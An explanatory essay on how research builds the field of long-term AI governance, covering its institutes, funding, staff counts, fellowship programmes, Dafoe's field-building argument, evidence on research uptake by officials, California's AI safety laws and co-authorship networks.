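# How Research Builds the Field of Long-Term AI Governance

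## Background: the field, its organisations and its training programmes

AI governance is the study and design of the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its long-term branch focuses on advanced AI, especially risks that would be severe and hard to reverse, such as humans losing control of AI systems or terrorists using them to make biological weapons. Probably hundreds of people work in this branch, at university centres, charities, think tanks, AI companies and government offices. Many of their organisations train newcomers as well as write papers. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led one of the field's founding research groups, argued in 2020 that most of the value of governance research comes from something other than the papers themselves.

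### What the field covers

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, defines the field broadly as both the study and the "shaping" of the rules and institutions that affect AI research, development, deployment and use. The aim is to help the world choose what role advanced AI will play. By this definition, the field includes advisers who help draft regulations as well as professors.

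The reviewer sorts the work by its purpose. Problem-clarifying research examines what governments and companies will face: how soon very capable systems might arrive, who will build them and what could go wrong. Option-identifying research examines who could act on the problem (a ministry, a chip supplier, a standards body) and how. Prescriptive work makes concrete proposals, such as a licensing regime or a new international body. The reviewer found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals, and estimated that the review captured at most about 70 per cent of the research, partly because so much of it is unpublished.

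Two examples of such research come from the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in London. Luca Righetti built a model that converts AI systems' test results into estimates of bioterrorism risk. He estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He stressed that the uncertainty was high. Aidan Homewood and colleagues studied how an outside party could check whether an AI company is keeping to its own published safety framework.

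Technical AI safety is a neighbouring field whose researchers work on the AI systems themselves. They try to find out what goes on inside a neural network, test models for dangerous capabilities, or look for training methods that make a model do what its developers intend. Governance researchers work on the rules and incentives that affect the people who build and use those systems. The two fields depend on each other, since a regulator who wants to set a safety threshold needs a test that can detect when a model has crossed it.

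The line between governance and AI ethics is harder to draw. AI ethics has mostly dealt with systems already in use and with issues such as discrimination, privacy and accountability. Long-term governance researchers give more weight to future systems and catastrophic outcomes, but this is a difference of emphasis, and many researchers do both. *Advanced AI Governance* does not enforce a boundary, and includes studies of present-day AI and even of other technologies where they offer useful lessons. This is sensible for a reading list but makes the size of the field harder to measure.

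### From one Oxford institute to many organisations

Much of the long-term branch grew out of the University of Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. FHI's staff studied threats to humanity's survival, and AI became one of their main subjects. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* lists Elon Musk, the European Research Council and a charity, the Future of Life Institute, among FHI's funders.

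GovAI dates its beginning to 2016. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, describes the most impressive AI systems of the time, DeepMind programs that played Go and Atari games, as "more or less toys". The group started from the premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, a premise Garfinkel now calls speculative for its time. It became part of FHI, and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* lists it among the FHI spin-offs that later became independent.

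In 2018 the group published a research agenda, Dafoe's *AI Governance*. It framed the overall problem, listed questions that could turn out to be pivotal, and gave references on each. Part of its stated purpose was to introduce researchers to the subject and orient them in it, so it was a recruitment aid as well as a plan of work.

According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. The statement attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds", as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg, a former member, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warned that his history was neither unbiased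 nor complete. On The Decoder's reading, the report concedes that FHI might have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relations with the faculty.

By the time the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed, other organisations were working on its subjects. Its closing statement mentions AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres. GovAI moved its office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025, in what it calls its first full year as an independent organisation. That October it opened its first fellowship in Washington, DC.

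### Who does the research and who pays for it

Universities still house some of the work. Researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence study governance alongside ethics and the humanities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded in 2019, is a think tank within Georgetown University. CSET claims in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it quickly became the world's largest research organisation working on AI policy. Much of its research is on Chinese military procurement, semiconductors and biotechnology, so only part of it concerns long-term governance.

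GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) are independent nonprofits. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* divides the institute's work into legal research, consulting for governments, academia and industry, and field-building through fellowships and events. Field-building here means deliberate work to increase the number, skill, connections and standing of the people in a field. AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ governance staff. Governments have set up specialised bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some of these bodies carry out or enforce policy as well as study it.

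Companies and governments pay for their own teams, while the independent institutes rely mainly on philanthropy. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which until recently was called Open Philanthropy. GovAI's list of 2025 donors includes Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many smaller donors who gave through online platforms, but no government or AI company. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double what it spent in 2024. About 60 per cent went on people, including the fellows, and roughly 20 per cent on premises, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office.

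### How many people work in the field

The most detailed public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). It estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time employees work on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical AI safety, which covers governance, policy and advocacy. Its figures for 2022 were 300 and 100.

He found organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. For the non-technical organisations he also had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. Some of his entries show how mixed the category is:

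| Kind of body | Example | Non-technical full-time equivalents, as McAleese estimated them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent institute | GovAI | 40 |
| University centre | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| University think tank | CSET | 20 |
| AI company | Google DeepMind | 10 |
| Government body | European AI Office | 50 |
| Government body | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
| Advocacy group | Pause AI | 20 |
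| Philanthropic funder | Open Philanthropy | 15 |

The largest entry is a regulator, and the list also includes campaigners and grantmakers. The organisations that McAleese labels as advocacy account for about 80 of the 489 people in his published table. The figure for GovAI matches its total staff, only some of whom do research. The number of governance researchers at the listed organisations is therefore probably well below 500.

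Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the total was too high or too low. One who works at the Leverhulme Centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre did work relevant to the most advanced AI. Another, from a technical research centre at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so had missed academics who do the same work under another label, as well as many Chinese groups. McAleese accepted both points. His table also omits LawAI, which had more than 20 staff at the time. This suggests that the list of governance organisations has significant gaps.

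The growth since 2022 is less certain than the total. A rise from 100 to 500 people in three years would mean growth of about 70 per cent a year, but McAleese's own fitted trend for the non-technical side is about 30 per cent. Nearly 300 of the people in his 2025 table work at organisations that already existed in 2022. Either those organisations roughly tripled their relevant staff or, more likely, the 2022 figure missed many people. His count of people with the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, though researchers choose their own tags.

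Newer figures are vaguer and broader. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand", including those doing technical work. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the charity, has mentioned more recent commissioned estimates that remain unpublished. He was fairly confident that the number working on misalignment alone, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, was "thousands rather than tens of thousands". *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates safety staffing at the AI companies and suggests that everyone might fit on one transatlantic flight. None of these figures counts people working on governance specifically. McAleese's 500 remains the best available starting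 point for that, though it could easily be off by a few hundred in either direction.

### Growth at two institutes

Individual organisations' own figures are more reliable. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and its full-time staff, including visiting researchers, grew from around 30 to 40. It hopes to expand the research team by another 25 to 50 per cent in 2026.

The fellowship programme grew faster than the staff. Garfinkel gives a record 74 participants for 2025, but the talent chapter of the same GovAI report gives 81, an increase of 125 per cent on the year before. The report contains no explanation for the difference, but either figure is at least double the 2024 total of about 36 fellows. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000, or more than 200 for each place. GovAI expects to host around 100 fellows in 2026.

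LawAI also grew in 2025, on a smaller scale. Its core team went from 20 to 28, and it received 9.5 times as many applications for its seasonal research fellowship as in 2024. It also held three large events with more than 200 participants in total. Both institutes grew faster than the 30 per cent a year that McAleese estimated for the non-technical field as a whole, but two successful organisations reporting on themselves are not a representative sample.

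### What a research fellowship is

A research fellowship in this field is a fixed-term programme, usually lasting about three months, in which a junior researcher carries out a project supervised by an experienced one. GovAI's Seasonal Fellows choose their own project, attend seminars and question-and-answer sessions with experts, and have time set aside for meeting other researchers and practitioners. GovAI also offers one-year visiting posts called Research Scholar positions, which supported 15 people in 2025. It also runs a twelve-week, part-time policy course taught remotely.

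Other programmes mix governance with technical work. MATS, a research and training nonprofit, advertised a ten-week fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance for autumn 2026. It offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing budget come to about $30,000 per fellow over the ten weeks, before the cost of housing or supervision. AI companies have started to run programmes too. OpenAI announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027, with largely technical priorities.

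Organisations begin their case to philanthropic funders by pointing to a shortage of people. GovAI argues that expertise and staff are scarce in the institutions that will have to make decisions about AI, especially government bodies, and presents its training programmes as a way to reduce the shortage. MATS likewise describes its purpose in terms of the talent pipeline, the steps people take from first interest in a subject to a job in it.

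The format also suits funders, who pay for one cohort at a time and can enlarge, change or end the programme afterwards. A fellow produces a piece of supervised work within a few months, while a doctorate takes years. Someone from law or economics can try the field without giving up another career, and future employers can look at a fellow's work before offering a permanent post. Fellows usually do research, but for summer 2026 GovAI planned a trial track for people with experience in communications, operations, fundraising and similar work, who would spend the three months on a project other than traditional research.

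## The claim that most of the value lies outside the papers

In a 2020 essay, written while he led GovAI, Dafoe argued against judging research fellowships by the fellows' papers alone. Many of those papers will never reach a minister or a chief executive, so someone who looked only at them might conclude that funders are wasting much of their money.

### From research to decisions

Dafoe starts from the premise that someone will eventually make a very important decision about AI. That person might be an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or a head of state. Earlier research can help them only if it has left behind something they can use, which Dafoe calls an asset. In his two-stage "asset-decision model", research creates assets, which later help someone make an important decision well.

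Of the assets on his list, technical solutions and strategic insights can often be written down in a document. A shared perception of the risks and a more cooperative outlook are attitudes that spread among people. The rest are competent, well-motivated advisers and the credibility, authority and connections that get people to listen to them. A single project can produce several of these assets. For example, Luca Righetti published an estimate of bioterrorism risk, but he also knows which of his assumptions affect the answer most, and a health ministry with a slightly different question could call him.

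Funders and researchers disagree about which assets to fund. Under what Dafoe calls the product model, research is worth funding mainly because it yields written answers to specific questions. He thinks this model suits applied research on a well-defined problem, such as the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knew beforehand what a useful result would be. He also thinks researchers have their own reasons to keep the model popular, because grant applications do better with a concrete story about what the money will produce and careers depend heavily on publications.

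He prefers a field-building model, on which supporting research today is valuable mostly because it enlarges the field and improves the insight, expertise, connections and authority of the people in it. He names five assets besides the written product:

- (a) Research brings people with diverse expertise to work on AI governance.
- (b) Researchers become more competent on the relevant issues as a by-product of doing the research.
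- (c) People with thoughtful views on long-term risks gain prestige and intellectual authority, the standing that leads others to give weight to their judgement.
- (d) The field grows. Its network expands, it reaches new pools of talent, career paths improve, and it gains absorptive capacity, which here means the ability to take in and develop junior people.
- (e) Organisations screen, train and place junior researchers, and give them credentials, visible marks such as a fellowship from which an employer can infer ability.

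Dafoe estimates that "perhaps ~80%" of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He gives the product a larger share for AI safety research, though still less than half. He does not explain the difference, but one likely reason is that an engineer can apply a published training method without meeting its inventor, while somebody has to adapt a treaty proposal to the governments negotiating.

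### The example of nuclear weapons

Dafoe's main example is the international control of AI, which he regards as one of the field's most important problems. Intense competition, especially between militaries, might one day make AI development dangerous for the whole world. He predicts that any blueprint written many years in advance is "almost guaranteed to fail", because nobody can know which governments will be strong, what the risks will be or which parts of AI development anyone will be able to control.

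Dafoe thinks the attempt to plan is still worthwhile because of what it teaches the planner. He says he learned a great deal about international control from research, reading and conversation. Much of this was tacit knowledge that he found hard to write down, but he could draw on the most important lessons when a particular situation arose.

Dafoe compares the problem with the attempt to control nuclear weapons. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched their political consequences. This helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others anticipate that only global control could prevent a catastrophic arms race. But when governments tried to negotiate such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details Wells could not have foreseen. Dafoe mentions bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the technicalities of producing atomic weapons, the rules of the new United Nations,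 and the personalities of Truman, Stalin and several others.

The most serious plan of the time was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it relied on transparency and cooperative security measures rather than immediate punishment, and it depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Dafoe believes the report would not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost scuttled it. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, then altered the plan and presented his version on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) calls Baruch's version revolutionary, but it failed.

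Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts on a wide range of issues who can adapt their knowledge to a particular negotiation and who already have the trust of the people with power "in the room". He thinks AI calls for even more varied expertise, because the technology and the geopolitics are harder to predict.

The history fits Dafoe's argument but doesn't support any particular percentage. Bush and Oppenheimer were as expert as anyone could be, and international control still failed. We can't know whether it would have succeeded in 1946 with the larger community of arms control specialists that existed by the 1960s. Groves also complicates the argument, because he had authority and access and did harm with them. Dafoe says in a footnote that Groves used his monopoly on information to convince American decision-makers, wrongly, that their country would remain the only nuclear power for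 a long time. The value of asset (c) therefore depends on whether the people who gain authority are right.

Written products also did more in this story than Dafoe's conclusion suggests. Wells took part in no negotiations and influenced Szilard through print. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was a report. Six months after the essay, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviewed the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies. Some of what is hard to distil can evidently go into a paper, where people who never met either author can read it.

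### Why the papers should still be good

Dafoe says that the best way to get the other assets may still be to concentrate on producing good research. He therefore doesn't treat the 80 per cent figure as a reason to tell junior researchers to worry less about their papers and more about meeting people.

He draws a comparison with government funding of basic science. Funders award grants and fellowships mainly on the merits of the proposed research, but governments justify the spending on the basis of its by-products. These include a national supply of experts, networks of talent, spin-off companies, career opportunities and the capacity to use cutting-edge science from elsewhere. A funding body that tried to buy the by-products directly, regardless of the quality of the science, would probably get less of both.

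Dafoe does not explain why this should carry over to AI governance, but there are plausible reasons. A supervisor learns little about a junior researcher's ability from a project that neither takes seriously. The researcher learns most from trying to get a difficult argument right. An official who has read one careless paper will be slower to take its author's call. If these reasons hold, the quality of the paper affects most of the five assets, and it is odd to treat the paper's share of the value as separate from theirs.

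### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Dafoe presents the figure as a judgement and gives no derivation. He does not weigh the five assets separately, and some of them overlap. For example, the growing competence in (b) is hard to tell apart from the training in (e). He also does not specify the unit or time period for measuring value.

Dafoe also had an interest in the answer, since GovAI trains people and still lists his essay among the papers on its website. An institute whose reports have had little visible effect can always reply that its influence lies in its alumni, and a critic would find that hard to disprove. But Dafoe fairly points out that researchers who promise funders a useful report have an interest in the product model. By 2020 he had also seen more governance research from the inside than almost anyone else. His estimate is useful as an informed guess that the written product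 accounts for well under half of the value, but the number itself should carry little weight.

Another problem is that some of the value Dafoe places outside the papers may be the value of later papers by the same people. Suppose a fellow writes a forgettable paper on auditing AI companies in 2020, learns the subject by doing so, and six years later drafts an auditing standard that a government adopts. Under the field-building model, the benefit counts as a result of the fellow's training, even though it reached the world through a document.

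### Dividing the credit between a paper and an expert

Even with perfect information, there may be no single correct figure for the share of the value that comes from a paper. Suppose a parliamentary committee is preparing a law on AI audits. In this invented example, a good paper alone would improve the law by 2 units, and a trained expert without the paper would improve it by 5. Together they would improve it by 10, because the expert can answer questions about the paper and adapt its proposals to the bill. The paper therefore adds 2 units if there is no expert, but 5 if the expert is already involved.

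If the committee already has the paper, adding the expert raises the total from 2 to 10, a gain of 8, or 80 per cent of the final value. If it already has the expert, adding the paper raises the total from 5 to 10, a gain of 5, or 50 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the shares add up to 130 per cent because each credits the asset added second with all 3 of the units that come only from having both.

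Economists often handle this with the Shapley value, which is the average of what an asset adds across every order in which the assets could arrive.

| Order of arrival | Paper adds | Expert adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper first, then expert | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expert first, then paper | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 3.5 | 6.5 | 10 |

The expert now gets 65 per cent and the paper 35 per cent, which is the same as splitting the 3 extra units equally. But other methods would give the expert 50 or 80 per cent, so two people who agreed on every fact about the committee could still disagree about whether half or 80 per cent of the value lay outside the paper.

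The Shapley value divides credit so that the shares add up, but a funder deciding what to buy needs to know how much the next paper or expert would add to what already exists. An expert adds 8 if officials have proposals but nobody to explain them, and a paper adds 5 if a ministry has capable staff but no concrete proposal to work from. The choice also depends on cost: starting from nothing, if the expert costs three times as much as the paper, the paper gives slightly more for the money (2 units against about 1.7). In a research fellowship, the funder may not be able to choose between them, since writing the paper is part of how the expert learns the subject.

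### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Evidence that research findings changed a policy without years of network-building first would support the product model. The best such evidence comes from local government in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments conducted there with the help of a national confederation of municipalities.

In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Hjort and colleagues then offered them the result of a real study in exchange for lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, under certain assumptions about the tickets' value. Those who bought a result moved their estimate roughly a third of the way towards it on average,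 and further when the study was large. About a quarter of them did not change their estimate at all.

The second experiment measured what governments did. It took place at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a session on raising local tax revenue and used the other 937 as a comparison group. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors (37.9) came. For 45 minutes, an instructor explained what several randomised trials had found about letters reminding people to pay their taxes, answered questions, and handed out a printed summary.

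Surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32 per cent of the comparison municipalities were using reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to about 20 points. Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, because keen mayors were presumably more likely to attend. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who never came.

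Other results make a real effect more likely. Tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to exaggerate, reported an increase of the same size. Their beliefs about the letters had also become more accurate, which suggests the information spread within the town hall. The session had no effect on an unrelated practice, electronic procurement.

This is a success for the product model. The mayors heard a short account of some findings and took home a summary, and some of them changed what their governments did. They had not trained as researchers or joined a network of experts.

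However, Hjort and colleagues chose a cheap, simple and not obviously controversial policy that multiple trials had already shown to work. Nobody has run randomised trials of a licensing regime for AI companies. The mayors also received the findings at a conference run by an organisation they trusted, in a session that carried the names of Columbia and Harvard. The researchers say that findings from another source might have been received differently, and they could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. They measured what a paper adds when a credible messenger is already present, which is the 5 in the invented example rather than the 2.

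Evidence from American cities suggests that findings have less influence. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 trials in which 30 cities had worked with a "nudge unit", a team that applies behavioural science to public services, to test changes to their letters and emails. Although the cities had helped design the trials and had results from their own residents, they adopted the new version in only 27 per cent of cases. The adoption rate was 30 per cent when the new version did significantly better in statistical terms and 25 per cent when it did worse.

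Staff continuity made more difference than that. Cities adopted the change in 33 per cent of cases where the employee who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19 per cent where that employee had left. Whether the city already used the letter mattered most. Cities that had been sending it before the trial kept the improved version in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent where the letter was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute most of this gap to organisational inertia, and city employees said they needed decision-makers to prioritise the change more than they needed stronger evidence. Inertia has little place in either of Dafoe's models, but it may favour experts who know an institution well enough to see which existing procedure could be used to implement a new rule.

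### A report that became a law

AI governance now has its own example of a written proposal that visibly shaped legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophic harms from frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts that published its final report in June 2025.

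The report's influence on the law is unusually easy to trace. In July, Wiener amended another bill, SB 53, to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as an attempt "to implement the report's recommendations". Legislators also cited the report in the bill's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it extends protections for whistleblowers.

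It is less clear how much of this would have happened without the report. Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models since at least the year before. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that New York was considering its own law at the time, so the ideas were not confined to one document. The report's main effect was probably to make a bill acceptable to the governor, who would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed his own experts' advice. It had that advantage because Newsom had commissioned it, and an identical report from unknown graduate students might have had no effect.

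Legislators also adopted only some of the proposed measures. SB 53 left out the third-party audits and the "kill switch" for certain AI systems included in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

The audits returned a year later, when Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law creates a system for recognising independent organisations that can assess AI models, though no developer has to commission an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, claimed that it puts into law one of the working group's primary recommendations. McNerney wrote the bill and had good reason to advertise the connection, but the link is plausible. The idea also had outside support. A California State Assembly analysis lists a group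 called Fathom as the sponsor of legislation on AI auditors. The report kept the recommendation available, but people who cared about it had to turn it into law.

### Whether papers matter more now than in 2020

Dafoe conceded that the product model becomes more appropriate as particular governance problems come into focus, grow more urgent and need a written solution. His extreme example was drafting a constitution for an important new institution. Even then, he added, the tacit knowledge of the experts involved would remain critical.

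For some problems those conditions now hold. Under SB 813, California's recognised assessors must use credible methodologies and remain independent of the companies they assess, so somebody has to define what makes a method of testing AI systems credible. A companion law, AB 1405, bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing assessors inside frontier AI companies and developing a kill switch that the government could verify. A researcher who can draft a workable rule on any of these points already has a reader for it, as did the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers.

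For audits, incident reporting and company safety frameworks, the 80 per cent figure probably understates the importance of the written product today. But international control of AI, the case Dafoe had most in mind, is still far less defined. Nobody knows which governments would join an agreement, what they would agree to limit or how they would check on one another, so a detailed plan faces most of the objections he raised in 2020.

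Urgency makes existing experts more valuable, as well as the papers they can write. Newsom's order convened another expert group, this time to recommend how the state could strengthen its AI safety laws, and the state can fill such a group only with people who already know the subject. Urgency reduces the value of newcomers who will not be ready in time, but how much depends on the deadline. AB 1405 originally set January 2029 for the compulsory registration of AI auditors, and someone who began a fellowship this year could know a great deal about auditing by then.

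## How joint research connects people

Officials filling an expert group usually start with people they know and ask them for more names. Dafoe lists such connections among the assets. Researchers make many of them by working on papers with other people, though few set out to build a network.

### Why a joint paper makes a stronger tie than a meeting

A lawyer and a machine-learning engineer might spend four months writing about which accidents AI companies should have to report. The engineer explains which failures leave a trace in a company's records, and the lawyer explains why a court would reject the engineer's first definition of "accident". By the end, each knows whether the other meets deadlines, checks sources and can admit a mistake, which they would not have learned from a short conversation at a conference.

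The sociologist Mark Granovetter judged the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. Co-authors spend a lot of time together and owe each other work. They also confide in each other to a limited extent, by showing each other drafts they would be embarrassed to publish. Since both names go on the paper, each has a reason to care about the other's reputation years later.

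Other parts of research life connect people to varying degrees. A supervisor and a junior researcher work closely but unequally, and the supervisor often writes the junior's references. A visiting post or a shared office gives people months of unplanned conversation. A workshop brings many people together for a day or two, long enough to find a future co-author. Formal peer review connects people less, since reviewers are often anonymous, but researchers also send drafts to colleagues before publication. Dafoe's 2020 essay thanks nine people by name for specific input, including GovAI's Ben Garfinkel and the philosopher Toby Ord.

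People use these ties to get things they would struggle to find in print. A colleague may pass on an unpublished draft, the name of an official who understands a regulation, or a warning that somebody has already tried an idea. The ties also help people get jobs, because a director who is hiring can ask a candidate's former co-author what the candidate was like to work with.

Groups can also meet for years without forming such ties. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how AI safety and AI ethics researchers sometimes share conferences and standards meetings but talk past each other. Each side has its own panels, states its priorities and avoids the difficult questions. The paper calls this "compartmentalized coexistence". It helps hold a coalition together, but researchers on one side may reinvent concepts the other side already has. Gyevnár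 and Kasirzadeh prefer joint work, such as evaluations that both sides design.

### Invisible colleges and weak ties

In 1972 the sociologist Diana Crane published a book on "invisible colleges", the informal circles in which researchers at many institutions exchange ideas on a subject. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) summarises an invisible college as having an elite of productive, highly visible scientists and a "scatter" of less eminent ones whose attachment to the field may be looser.

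Long-term AI governance fits this description fairly well. *Advanced AI Governance* describes a community that has "come into its own" and draws on many bodies of research, but still lacks clarity about its research programmes. In 2020, the acknowledgements in Dafoe's essay were a better guide to the community's members than any university's list of departments.

Granovetter argued in 1973 that new information often comes through weak ties, such as acquaintances, because close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news. For example, a research fellow in London who is writing about export controls on AI chips might have colleagues who have read the same papers she has. A former classmate in a trade ministry, whom she speaks to twice a year, may be the only person who can tell her that officials are about to redraft the controls.

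Strong ties are better for favors that take more effort or trust. The classmate can mention the redraft in one message, but he is unlikely to spend a weekend correcting her paper or risk his reputation by recommending her. A researcher needs both kinds of tie, and a fellowship that seats all its fellows in one room may give them many strong ties but few weak ones.

### A larger network and a better connected one

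A cohort of 80 fellows contains 3,160 possible pairs (80 × 79 ÷ 2). If each fellow writes with one partner, the cohort forms only 40 co-author ties. Doubling the cohort would double the number of ties, but might not connect anyone to a new kind of expertise.

It matters which people a joint paper connects. In an invented example, Ana, Bo, Carl and Dina work on governance, and each has written with the other three. Eva, Finn, Gita and Hugo are engineers who have also all written with one another. Mira has written one paper with Dina and another with Eva, so an idea can travel from Ana to Hugo in four steps, through Dina, Mira and Eva.

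| Network | People | Ties | Pairs with some path between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 | 14 | 36 of 36 |
| Ana leaves | 8 | 11 | 28 of 28 |
| Mira leaves | 8 | 12 | 12 of 28 |
| Two more governance researchers join and write with everyone in their group, then Mira leaves | 10 | 21 | 21 of 45 |
| Ana and Hugo write a paper, then Mira leaves | 8 | 13 | 28 of 28 |

Ana has three co-authors and Mira has only two, but the groups would lose their connection if Mira left and keep it if Ana did. Recruiting two more governance researchers would add nine co-author ties, but the groups would still be disconnected without Mira. A single paper by Ana and Hugo would keep them connected. A funder who counted only people or ties would prefer the recruits to the paper.

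Dafoe himself connects organisations in this way. GovAI's profile *Allan Dafoe* lists him as the institute's founder and an affiliate, and gives his current job as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In an interview, 80,000 Hours also introduced him as a founder of the Cooperative AI Foundation and a visiting scholar at an AI governance programme in Oxford. Through such roles, one person can connect an AI company, a charity and two research groups. If other people connect them too, no single departure would separate them.

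### Metropolis or Island

Dafoe's essay also calls for people concerned about long-term risks to build a "Metropolis", a hub with dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

His reason was uncertainty about which kind of AI would cause trouble. If the main danger is one system far more capable than humans, especially one that improves itself rapidly, a small group could reasonably concentrate on AI safety and on the few organisations likely to build such a system. But AI might arrive as many different systems, or spread through the economy as electricity did. Then the harm could come from something fairly mundane, such as better satellite image analysis making a country's nuclear weapons easier to target. To understand that risk, the field needs people who know about nuclear deterrence.

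These subjects also affect one another, as competition policy and great-power rivalry do in Dafoe's example. An antitrust lawyer and a specialist on China could each give sensible advice that undermines the other's, and they are more likely to notice the conflict if they work together.

Dafoe concedes that a Metropolis makes it harder to set priorities. A group that gives some weight to every subject has to keep deciding what to fund, while one that has ruled out most subjects has few choices to make. People on an Island also share a vocabulary, so they can criticise a draft without first explaining the basics, and they may speak more freely among friends. In a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe again argued for a field of broad scope, but with robust collaboration inside it. That seems right, since Mira can do little to help engineers who never talk to Eva.

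### How separate safety and ethics researchers are

The largest measurement of such ties concerns a neighbouring divide, between AI safety and AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security, held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 papers, by 20,690 authors, that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also classified as relevant.

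Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and as mixed otherwise. They labelled authors by combining the scores of each author's papers. After they dropped everyone with only one paper, the network had 4,564 people, with a tie between any two who had written a paper together.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of the ties joined authors from the same side. The invented network is similar, with 12 of its 14 ties, or 86 per cent, inside a group. A network with a high percentage of such ties can still connect everyone, so Roytburg and Miller also measured distance. They found that 16.9 per cent of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random over the same network.

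A few very prolific people link safety and ethics researchers, but they would link almost any two sets of machine-learning researchers. The 1 per cent of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics authors. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

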